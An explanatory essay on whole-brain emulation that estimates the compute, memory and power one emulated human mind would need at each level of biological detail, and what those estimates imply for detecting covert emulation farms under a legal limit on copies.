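# Compute Cost per Emulated Mind and the Detectability of Covert Emulation Farms

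## What an emulated mind is and why copies might be hidden

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular person's mind as a computer program. Researchers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them, model mathematically how each type of cell responds to its inputs, and connect the modeled cells as the scan recorded. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared this to porting software, because a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works. If the scan and the cell models were good enough, the copy would respond to the world much as the original would.

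Nobody has emulated a human mind. If someone does, the result will be a file that is easy to copy. Hanson pointed out that the number of such minds could then grow as fast as factories could build computers for them, since each copy would start out adult and trained. That prospect has led some people to want a legal limit on copies. The limit would bind only those whom the authorities could catch, so its effect would depend heavily on how many chips and how much electricity one emulated mind needs, and on whether anyone could hide a covert emulation farm (one or more unregistered computing sites that together run many copies).

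### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a definition by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation produces the same outputs as the thing it models when given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation produces the same outputs by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. That level is the smallest kind of part the model represents, such as a whole neuron, a piece of one, the concentration of a chemical, or a single molecule.

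A chatbot trained on somebody's diary picks up the writer's style and opinions and can be very convincing on the subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the writer never recorded, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain of the person who wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory if the brain had stored it, or report that there was none. But an emulation has to store the state of trillions of connections between neurons, so it needs far more hardware than the chatbot, which can run on a handful of chips that no inspector would notice.

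Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum for calling a model an emulation. The model needs a complete and verified wiring diagram, neurons divided into compartments, many cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, interacting systems of chemical signals, time steps of a microsecond or less, and a roughly complete body. A model can meet this minimum and still be a poor copy, because faithfulness, or how closely its predictions match the living brain, is measured separately.

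### How far off a human emulation is

The closest thing to a working example is a simulated fruit fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections with experience. It therefore does not yet meet the minimum for an emulation given above.

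At human scale there is only a feasibility test. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a 2024 simulation of all 86 billion neurons, which researchers at Fudan University ran on a supercomputer with 14,000 GPUs, the parallel processors that also run AI. The model covered about five minutes of brain time and ran 120 times slower than real time. Its wiring was largely guessed from an MRI scan of one researcher's own brain, and it had five to ten times too few connections per neuron. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) covers a different kind of project, a plan to train a brain model on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. Its feasibility is in doubt. Even if it succeeds, the model would be a simulation rather than an emulation if it learned to match the recordings without reproducing the mechanism behind them.

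Zanichelli and colleagues give no date for a human emulation. Schons, who led their project, tentatively estimates that one could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, if someone first emulates a brain of under a million neurons. That date has an error bar of another 20 to 50 years. Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data, so a copy of a specific person would come even later.

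Sceptics answer that biologists have had the wiring diagram of a tiny worm since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Schons replies that the worm is a bad test because it thrashes about under the microscope and nobody has recorded more than about half of its 300 neurons at once. That seems fair, but it implies that recording is the bottleneck, and recording gets harder in a large brain.

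AI could shorten this timetable, though Schons doubts it will do so by much, since so many of the steps involve chemistry on real tissue. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, considers the same physical bottlenecks but estimates that, once superintelligent AI exists, the work would take perhaps six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. The late 2040s date is therefore a guess that assumes AI does not take over the research.

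### Why anyone would limit copies

The best-known reason for making many copies is economic. Hanson's 1994 version of the argument begins with a contract lawyer who has become an "upload", his word at the time for an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on what it could earn. Each copy then gets the same offer. Every new lawyer lowers the wage for legal work, and copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest she would accept. Even if most lawyers refuse to be copied, a few willing ones can fill the whole market, so Hanson expects wages to fall quickly to almost the lowest that any of them would accept.

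Hanson later broke that wage into its parts, in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* In symbols that Hanson did not use, the wage *w* for a type of job tends towards

$$w \approx h + \frac{T}{n} + p$$

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, *T* is the cost of training an emulation for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies who share that cost, and *p* is whatever extra it takes to get two capable emulations to compete. Make a million copies and *T/n* all but vanishes. With enough willing candidates *p* is small too, and what remains is *h*. The 2016 book *The Age of Em* has the same result. In a passage that the economics blog Econlib reprinted, Hanson writes that competition should lower wages "to near the full cost of the computer hardware". So the floor in 1994 was what the most willing copy would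 accept, and by 2016 it was the copy's running cost. The two meet if selection favours minds that will work for their own upkeep, which is what Hanson expects.

The book passage assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. A limit on copies weakens the argument because it stops willing emulations from copying themselves freely. Another objection is that technical progress could make labour productive enough to hold wages up for a while. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* allows for this in the parallel case of AI workers, but still finds a fall highly plausible in the long run, when land and energy become the scarce resources.

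Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* recommends taxing copying rather than banning it, because total wealth would rise, the copies would have chosen their lives, and the tax could compensate the losers. It predicts a ban only as the reaction of frightened voters. Supporters of a limit on copying worry about more than wages. Hanson's blog post *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* describes a camp that sees little value in minds living at bare subsistence and wants "strong limits on reproduction of everything" to prevent selection from starting. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) raises the problem of mass-produced minds with very strong claims on resources and influence. One person, one vote is hard to keep when someone can make a thousand copies of themselves before an election. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) warned that groups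 of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group could override human values, though such groups might also help solve global coordination problems.

### Why copies might be hidden

Hanson raised the possibility of evasion from the start, writing that even under a world government "covert uploading and copying might happen". In an interview with io9, Hanson said that the further a legal minimum wage rises above the natural wage, the more eager businesses would be to evade it with hidden copies, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. The same reasoning applies to a limit on copies. If the limit holds the wage above *h*, each hidden copy earns its owner the difference, so a more effective limit makes breaking it more profitable. Hanson made a similar point about slavery in the same interview, saying that it pays little when wages are near subsistence and that high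 wages drew slavers in.

Emulated labour would not be profitable at today's prices. The LessWrong memo, a rough calculation made with an AI model's help, estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, the same amount of work would cost 40 times as much as the professional's. Hardware would have to become far cheaper before a labour farm made sense, and by then ordinary AI would probably do the work for less. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model. Cheap labour would call for the largest farms, but it therefore looks like the weakest motive, except for work that specifically requires a human mind.

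The other motives, such as private research, depend less on price. Zanichelli and colleagues list drug testing among the reasons to build emulations, and a hidden copy would let a company test without ethics review. Hanson considered an uglier use, in which someone alters a mind with the equivalent of drugs or torture, then restarts from the same saved state and tries something else. Hanson did not advocate this, but expected that if such methods worked, "someone somewhere would likely use them".

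Personal survival is another motive for hiding copies. Hanson noted that backups would allow near immortality for those who could afford it. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), an MIT Technology Review article that ChinaTechNews reposted, describes technologists who are already trying to keep minds going after death, some by freezing brains and others by uploading. A rich person who had used up a legal allowance of copies might well want one more in a safe place. A backup that isn't running needs only storage, so a search for computers that use a lot of power would miss it.

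The last motive is cruelty, for its own sake or for gain. Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners", and that torturing an uploaded mind need not leave physical evidence. In the io9 interview, the purposes include extracting secrets, and even a credible threat to steal and torture a copy would give power over the original. People disagree about whether an emulation would feel anything. Those who believe it would feel have the strongest reason to care about small hidden sites, since even one captive could be harmed there.

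### The units

Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. Memory is measured in bytes. A gigabyte (GB) is 10^9 bytes and a petabyte (PB) is 10^15. Memory matters as well as speed because a brain model has to keep the state of every connection quickly accessible, even while most connections are idle.

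A rack of 72 recent AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, enough to supply 100 American homes. A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kilowatts.

The H100-equivalent is a unit for counting different AI chips together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines it as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. The unit measures only speed, but emulations also need memory. An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so a petabyte would fill the memory of 12,500 H100s. An emulation's footprint is the chips, power, cooling and floor space it needs to run.

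### The argument to test

The case that a limit on copies will eventually become unenforceable by search runs as follows.

1. A limit on copies holds only if the authorities find hidden copies.
2. A search finds a site only if the site exceeds a detection threshold, the size below which the search method cannot tell it from ordinary buildings.
3. The smallest useful site holds one emulation.
4. The footprint of one emulation shrinks with time.
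5. So search stops working at some date.

Premise 1 leaves out prevention. If regulators tracked every chip from the factory, someone planning a covert farm might never get the hardware. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of enforcing AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat chip tracking and the search for hidden sites as separate tasks, and conclude that search fails first as the necessary hardware shrinks. Premise 2 holds for satellites, which they consider reliable above about 10 MW, but an informer can report a site of any size. Premise 3 takes one mind as the unit because a farm's owner can put each copy in a different building. It would be wrong if the owner could also split a single mind between buildings.

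Premise 4 is the most uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a gain of about 1.6 times a year in chip performance per watt, which reduces the power needed for a fixed computation. But nobody knows which computation a human emulation requires. Estimates for the brain run from around 10^15 FLOP/s to more than 10^19, depending on the level of detail. If neuroscientists learn that individual molecules matter, the requirement could rise by more than decades of better chips would offset. It could also fall if someone finds a way to compress an emulation without losing the person.

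For step 5 to follow, the footprint must shrink below the threshold, and the threshold must not fall as searchers improve their methods. The argument also doesn't show that search will stop working only after the first emulation. If Schons is right about the late 2040s and chips keep improving until then, search could stop working before any emulation exists.

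## How many operations each level of detail requires

Moving an emulation one level down, from whole neurons to pieces of neurons or from there to chemical concentrations, multiplies the arithmetic by a thousand or more. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a ladder of such levels, and later estimates mostly start from their tables. Their method is multiplication. For each level they counted the quantities a model must keep up to date (*N*), the operations it takes to update one of them (*c*) and the number of updates per second (*f*):

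$$\text{FLOP/s} = N \times c \times f$$

For a human brain running in real time, they got these figures:

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Updates per second | Storage (PB) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | average activity of 10^8 groups with 10^13 connections | 100 | 0.05 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses | 1,000 | 8 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages, currents and ions in 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10 | 10^22 |
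| Chemical concentrations | 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10^25 |
| Proteins | 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| Positions of protein complexes | the same, at 100 locations in each compartment | 10^6 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 3 × 10^11 | 10^43 |

Sandberg and Bostrom call these order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". The table lists 10^18 FLOP/s for spiking neurons, but its inputs of 10^15 synapses, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates a second multiply to 10^19. Other sources, including AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, have copied the lower figure. A factor of ten is small in a table that spans 28 orders of magnitude, but it matters more when working out whether the machine would fit in one building.

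### Doing the brain's work without copying it

The lowest estimates are for matching what a brain can do, whether or not the machine works like one. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared several methods of estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a person, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

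Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that adds up what neurons and synapses appear to do, at whatever detail seems enough for the task, and gets 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method takes the computation machines need to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this to the retina in the 1980s and 1990s and estimated about 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this approach less because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

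Physics also suggests an upper limit on the computation needed. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every operation that matters erases at least one bit, a computer should not need many more operations per second than that. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive but finds some version of it persuasive.

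Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Under the distinction between simulation and emulation, a machine that does a particular lawyer's work as well as she does, but has none of her memories, is ordinary AI and not a copy of her. So although a single H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, the estimate does not show that a hidden emulation farm would be easy to run. It also assumes that memory and communication are never the bottleneck, which is a large assumption for anything that has to store a person's synapses.

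### Spiking neurons

A network of spiking neurons is the least detailed model that preserves an individual's wiring cell by cell. John Fiala, a neuroscientist at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, thought an emulation needed at least this level of detail to capture what is specific to one brain. Other participants thought the minimum was one level more detailed.

The simplest such model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the cell as a single point with one voltage *V*, which input pushes up and which leaks back towards rest:

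$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here *I* is the incoming current, *R* the resistance of the cell's membrane and *τ* the time the voltage takes to leak away. When *V* crosses a threshold, the model neuron fires, resets its voltage and sends a signal to its synapses, which connect it to other neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this takes 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond of brain time. For 86 billion neurons, that is 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as Carlsmith's figure. The model saves computation by leaving out bursts of firing, shifting thresholds and the shape of the cell.

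Synapses account for most of the computation in a spiking network, and nobody knows how many a human brain has. Estimates run from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The most precise one, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet. The 2025 calculations use 170 trillion for the whole brain, which leaves about 6 trillion for everything outside the neocortex, including the cerebellum, where most neurons are, and that may be too few. Sandberg and Bostrom used 10^15, the top of the range. When synapses dominate an estimate, this uncertainty alone can change it by a factor of ten.

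### Neurons cut into compartments

A neuron's input branches, called dendrites, can produce their own electrical spikes, and two signals that arrive together on one branch can have an effect they would not have on separate branches. To capture this, modellers divide the cell into short segments instead of treating it as a single point. They compute a voltage for each segment and let current flow between neighbouring segments.

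Within each compartment they usually use the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 from experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}m^3h(V-E_{Na}) - g_K n^4(V-E_K) - g_L(V-E_L)$$

The three subtracted terms are the currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* describe how far the ion channels have opened, and each has its own voltage-dependent equation. *C* is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, the *g*s are maximum conductances and the *E*s are the voltages at which each current stops. A compartment therefore has four changing quantities instead of one, and requires from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

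Zanichelli and colleagues worked out a middle case of this kind, which they describe as still far from full realism. It gives each neuron five compartments. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, which treats a synapse as holding a stock of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. The program steps everything forward 10,000 times per second. The count goes as follows:

$$\text{neurons: } 8.6\times10^{10} \times 3.45\times10^{6} \approx 3\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

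$$\text{synapses: } 1.7\times10^{14} \times 8\times10^{4} \approx 1.4\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The 80,000 FLOP/s for a synapse comes from about eight operations at each of the 10,000 steps. Between signals the model tracks the fraction *u* of the transmitter that the next signal will release, the fraction *x* of the stock that is available, and the current *I* into the receiving cell. Each drifts back to rest at its own speed:

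$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\frac{u}{\tau_f}, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{1-x}{\tau_d}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=-\frac{I}{\tau_s}$$

When a signal arrives, *u* jumps, the current rises in proportion to *ux*, and the stock falls by the amount released. A synapse requires about 43 times fewer operations than a neuron, but there are nearly 2,000 synapses per neuron, so synapses account for 98% of the total.

Human cortical neurons at rest fire between 0.5 and 4 times per second on average, so a synapse that updates 10,000 times per second has a signal to process in only a few of those updates. An event-driven program skips the rest. This probably explains why *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) estimates only 1 to 10 million operations per second for a digital neuron with its synapses, while the clock-driven count above gives about 160 million for the synapses alone. Schons's range implies roughly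 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The clock-driven total of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s is about 1/700 of the 10^22 in the 2008 table because the 2008 estimate assigns far more compute to neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 compartments, or 10,000 per neuron, while the 2025 model has five per neuron. They also allowed 10 million FLOP/s per compartment, compared with 690,000 in the 2025 model. Together, these assumptions raise the compute for neurons from 3 × 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP/s.

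Neither compartment count has been tested on a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, but that highly detailed models could need hundreds. At the 2025 figure for operations per compartment, neurons would require as many operations as synapses if each neuron had about 230 compartments. With 500, the total would be about 4 × 10^19, three times the middle case. The clock-driven estimate therefore stays within the same order of magnitude unless neurons need thousands of compartments, or far more elaborate ones. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, think neurons may overtake synapses as the main source of computation once models include learning and realistic dendrites. They add that realistic synapses also behave randomly, and each one needs its own source of random numbers.

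An appendix to the 2008 roadmap has a second estimate at this level, which contains two errors. It assumes 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 1,200 operations per compartment, for a total of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But 1,200 operations simulate only one millisecond of a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, so the total for a full second should be about 10^21. The appendix also gives the storage requirement as 1.12 × 10^28 bits, the result one gets by multiplying by the number of neurons twice. At 14 bytes for each of 10^15 compartments, the correct figure is 14 petabytes, which agrees well with the 10 petabytes in the main table. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the incorrect figure as the top of the range for storage.

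### Chemistry and single molecules

Below the electrical level, a model has to track the amounts of the chemicals that change how neurons behave. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 100 substances in each of 10^16 compartments, or 10^18 values. Each value is updated 10,000 times per second, at 1,000 operations per update. This requires 10^25 FLOP/s and 1,000 petabytes of storage. Including proteins multiplies both by ten.

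The 10^25 FLOP/s estimate is probably too high for this level of detail, because it assumes that every chemical must be updated as often as an electrical signal. Much of the chemistry behind learning takes minutes or hours. If a model updated those 10^18 values once a second, the requirement would fall to 10^21 FLOP/s. But some chemistry, such as calcium entering through an open channel, is fast and would still need short time steps, so the actual requirement could be anywhere between the two figures.

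Landauer's limit caps the number of bits a 20-watt brain can erase each second. A computer running at 10^25 FLOP/s would perform over a thousand times that many operations per second. If the argument from this limit is sound, most of that arithmetic would reproduce chemistry that the brain does not use to process information. The designers of an emulation could skip that arithmetic only if they knew which chemistry to leave out.

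At a finer level of detail, Bartol and colleagues (2025) simulated about 1,000 individual molecules moving and reacting in a single dendritic spine, one of the tiny bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit. They used a spine shape reconstructed from electron microscope images to study how parts of CaMKII, an enzyme involved in strengthening synapses, switch each other on. Simulating ten seconds of activity took roughly 2,400 processor core-hours.

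Simulating that one spine in real time would take about 860,000 cores, if the work could be split that finely. Simulating all 170 trillion synapses would take 1.5 × 10^20 cores. At roughly 10^10 FLOP/s per core, the whole brain would need about 10^30 FLOP/s, the same as the 2008 figure for tracking the locations of protein complexes. The agreement is partly luck, because a program like this spends much of its time drawing random numbers and looking for collisions, and FLOP/s is a poor measure of that work. The estimate is also probably too low, since the simulation covered only one signalling pathway on one side of the synapse, and a reasonably complete account of how a synapse learns might need 10 to 100 times more computation.

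The table's figure of 10^43 for simulating every atom assumes 10^25 molecules and a time step of one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Current atomic simulations usually cover nanoseconds, and rarely more than a few microseconds, even for a single ion channel, which may take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect atomic simulations to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for models that need less computation. If emulation needed this level of detail, there would be no emulation farms, hidden or legal.

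### What researchers have run

The best-documented human-scale simulations used simple neuron models and ran far slower than real time. In 2021, Japanese researchers published a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. They ran it on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer, which could reach 11.3 petaFLOP/s, and it was 578 times slower than real time. As a test, they simulated the reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. The model's output cells fired 50 to 80 times per second, within the range measured in animals.

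The 2024 Fudan run simulated the whole brain on 14,000 GPUs, but with only 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, compared with nearly 2,000 in the 2025 count. It modelled every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire point with four types of receptor. Only excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, could form long-range connections. The scans that guided the wiring divide the brain into 3-millimetre cubes. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

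Wang and Aimone estimate that the run covered about a tenth of the brain's synapses on about a tenth of an exascale computer (one that performs 10^18 FLOP/s), and conclude that the largest machines are in the right range for modelling every synapse. This holds for size but not for speed, because the run took 65 to 119 seconds for each second of brain time. At a tenth of an exaFLOP/s, that is a capacity of about 10^19 operations per second of brain time, even with simple neurons and most of the synapses missing. The chips could have performed that many operations, but moving data between them was the bottleneck. The Fudan team's main technical achievement was to reduce that traffic by sending it through relay machines, which cut the number of overlapping routes.

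The run is less informative about how much detail a brain model needs. After the team tuned the model to one man's MRI data, its predicted scans correlated with the real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. But an MRI signal averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over a second or more, so a model can match the signal even if its individual neurons are quite wrong.

### Which level is enough

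An emulation can stop at a given level of detail only if anything below that level affects the result solely through what happens at that level. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. A program that imitates an old computer can ignore the currents in its transistors, since they affect the result only through the bits they set. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies feed into large ones, so no coarse model predicts the flow. If the brain lacked it at every level, emulation would be impossible. This is a real concern, since stimulating one neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. But brains work despite being noisy, and if an emulation's errors were smaller than the noise, nobody could tell its behaviour from something the original might have done on another occasion.

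Participants in the 2007 workshop took an informal poll on the level of detail an emulation would need. Most chose a level between spiking neurons and chemical concentrations, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in the 2008 table, from 10^18 to 10^25. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might have to model the states or positions of protein complexes, but expected spiking neurons or electrophysiology to be enough for later ones, once researchers understood the basics. The workshop had only about a dozen guests, and they were presumably inclined to think brain emulation can work.

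Some people lose a great deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery and can still reason and talk. The argument for emulating the brain in less detail is that if it tolerates such losses, it might also tolerate slightly inaccurate neurons. This inference is weaker than it seems, because surgery removes some tissue and leaves the rest as it was, while a poor neuron model gets every cell wrong in the same direction.

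Drugs are a closer comparison because they also change cells throughout the brain, and people are much less robust to them. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and sleep loss disrupts memory storage by changing how cells make proteins. Small differences in single genes may also affect thinking, although the evidence is weaker. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might resemble the original person on a long course of an unknown drug, recognisable but with a different temperament and way of learning.

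That argument shows less about the required level of detail than people sometimes think. Benzodiazepines work mainly by strengthening the response of one type of receptor, GABA-A, to its transmitter. The Fudan model, though crude, already has GABA-A receptors with an adjustable strength, so a modeller could represent at least the drug's immediate effect by changing one number. The drugs do show that a model's parameters have to be right, but a molecule can matter a great deal and still need only one parameter.

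Modelling how those parameters change over a day or a year is harder, and most cost estimates leave it out. Both of the 2025 scenarios omit long-term changes in synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that such emulations could not form new memories. The scenarios also omit glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators, the slower chemical signals that shift the behaviour of whole populations of neurons. An emulation without long-term synaptic changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn anything from a longer conversation.

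Simulating simple learning would add almost nothing to the computation required. Under one standard rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. If that takes about 100 operations per signal and each synapse gets one signal per second, learning across the whole brain needs 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 0.1% of the clock-driven total. A more detailed rule that tracks calcium at each synapse might double that total.

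The simple learning rule fails to reproduce what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates, and nobody knows whether the richer rules hold outside the laboratory protocols that produced them. These rules approximate processes that involve enzyme cascades, gene activation and the building of new proteins. Biologists struggle to observe any of this at a single synapse in living tissue, let alone for days. Whether a few numbers per synapse can summarise these processes may be the most important uncertainty in the whole estimate. If they can, simulating learning takes little computation. Otherwise, an emulation must include some of the chemistry.

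The most plausible outcome seems to be a mixed model that uses a few compartments per neuron for fast electrical activity and updates slow chemistry only occasionally. A clock-driven emulation of this kind would need between 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP/s. This is a guess, and nobody has built such an emulation.

The owner of a covert farm might not need to emulate long-term learning, because they could restart each copy from the same saved state every few minutes. This suits some kinds of labour and most kinds of abuse, but not people who hope to survive as uploads. The most worrying uses may therefore be among those that require the least computation.

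### Experiments on small animals

Researchers can test these levels of detail directly on small animals, where they can map the wiring and record much of the neural activity. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building the most detailed model possible as a reference, then removing detail until the behaviour changes noticeably. The last version before that change shows which level was enough, at least for that animal.

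The computing power for this already exists for the fruit fly. Scaling the 2008 figures down to a fly's 139,255 neurons gives about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s for electrophysiology and 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for chemical concentrations. The supercomputer El Capitan, which has reached 1.74 exaFLOP/s, could in principle run the chemical version at about an eighth of real time. Researchers lack the data to fill in such a model. Schons wrote that, as of late 2025, no animal's wiring diagram came with a map of the molecules at its synapses.

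In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled over 127,000 fly neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire points, connected them according to the wiring diagram, and correctly predicted the roles of neurons in feeding and grooming. This gives some support to the view that simple spiking neurons suffice, but feeding and grooming are largely innate, so they don't test learning. A stronger test would train real flies to avoid an odour and check whether a model with a learning rule predicts which connections change and how long the memory lasts.

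The worm is better suited to testing whether a model needs chemical detail. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have proposed using light to stimulate them one after another while recording the rest, to show how each affects the others. Biologists can breed worms that lack a particular neuropeptide, a small protein that neurons release as a slow signal, and many of these mutants behave abnormally in specific ways. Deleting the peptide from a model that includes it should produce the same abnormality. If a purely electrical model could be adjusted to match the behavior of many such mutants equally well, that would be evidence against needing the chemical level.

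ZAPBench is a public contest in which models are given ten seconds of activity from over 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and must predict the next thirty. Entering models of the same brain at several levels of detail would show whether extra detail improves the prediction. But the recordings take about one frame per second, which blurs out individual spikes, so a contest like this can't distinguish models with point neurons from models whose neurons have compartments. Newer voltage imaging methods have recorded tens of thousands of fish neurons at nearly the speed of spikes, but only for short periods.

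Even clear results from all three animals would not settle how much detail a human brain requires. Mammalian neurons are larger than a fly's and have more complicated branches, so compartments may matter more in a human brain than in an insect's. The mouse is the obvious animal to check, but the best mouse recordings cover only 1 or 2% of the neurons at once.

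## From operations to chips, power and cooling

The five-compartment model of the human brain needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s if it updates every synapse at every time step. Running it would take more than the 14,000 Nvidia H100s implied by the chip's peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. That peak applies to a kind of arithmetic that a brain model hardly uses, and the chips would spend most of their time fetching data.

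### Why dividing by a chip's speed fails

An H100 reaches its peak speed only in its matrix units, which multiply large, dense grids of numbers. AI models consist mostly of such grids. Each neuron in a brain connects to only about 2,000 of 86 billion others, too few to form dense grids, so a brain model has to run on the chip's general-purpose cores. These perform about 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Dividing the operations per second that the emulation needs by that speed gives 209,000 chips.

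Even 209,000 assumes that every number is ready when a core needs it. That depends on memory capacity (how much data a chip can keep close at hand), memory bandwidth (how fast it can read that data) and how fast the links between chips let them exchange results. Hardware makers have improved computing speed far more than any of these. El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast as NEC's Earth Simulator of 2004, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but has only 540 times the memory.

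The LessWrong memo that gave $40,000 an hour for one emulation works through these limits in an appendix. Its author posts as djbinder, the handle listed by the news aggregator Pulse Augur. In a clock-driven model, the chips must read the state of every synapse 10,000 times per second. At 16 bytes per synapse, that comes to

$$1.7\times10^{14} \times 16\ \text{bytes} \times 10{,}000\ \text{per second} \approx 2.7\times10^{19}\ \text{bytes per second}$$

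or 27 exabytes per second (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes). An H100 reads about 3 terabytes per second, so the job would take 9 million of them.

A careful program could read memory less often by loading a block of synapses, advancing it by several steps and only then writing it back. This works because signals from other neurons take time to travel and can't affect the block in the meantime. If that cut the reads tenfold, 900,000 chips would be enough. Djbinder estimates that a clock-driven emulation would need 400,000 to 1,000,000 chips, which at 1.3 kilowatts each would draw 500 to 1,300 MW, too much to hide in a warehouse.

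### Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives

Nearly all of those reads do nothing useful, because a synapse between signals only drifts back towards rest. The equations for that drift have an exact solution. If *t* is the time since the last signal, the three quantities in the Tsodyks–Markram model are

$$u(t)=u_0\,e^{-t/\tau_f}, \qquad x(t)=1-(1-x_0)\,e^{-t/\tau_d}, \qquad I(t)=I_0\,e^{-t/\tau_s}$$

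An event-driven program therefore updates the synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating its current state in one step. Djbinder counts about 100 operations per update, 75 of them for the three exponentials. At one signal per second, the synapse needs about 100 operations per second instead of 80,000.

This shortcut doesn't work for neurons. In a Hodgkin–Huxley compartment, the ion channels and the voltage depend on each other, and no formula gives their later values directly, so the program has to update each compartment at every step. That takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The whole-brain total still falls from 1.4 × 10^19 to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 44, and the neurons' share of the arithmetic rises from 2% to about 95%.

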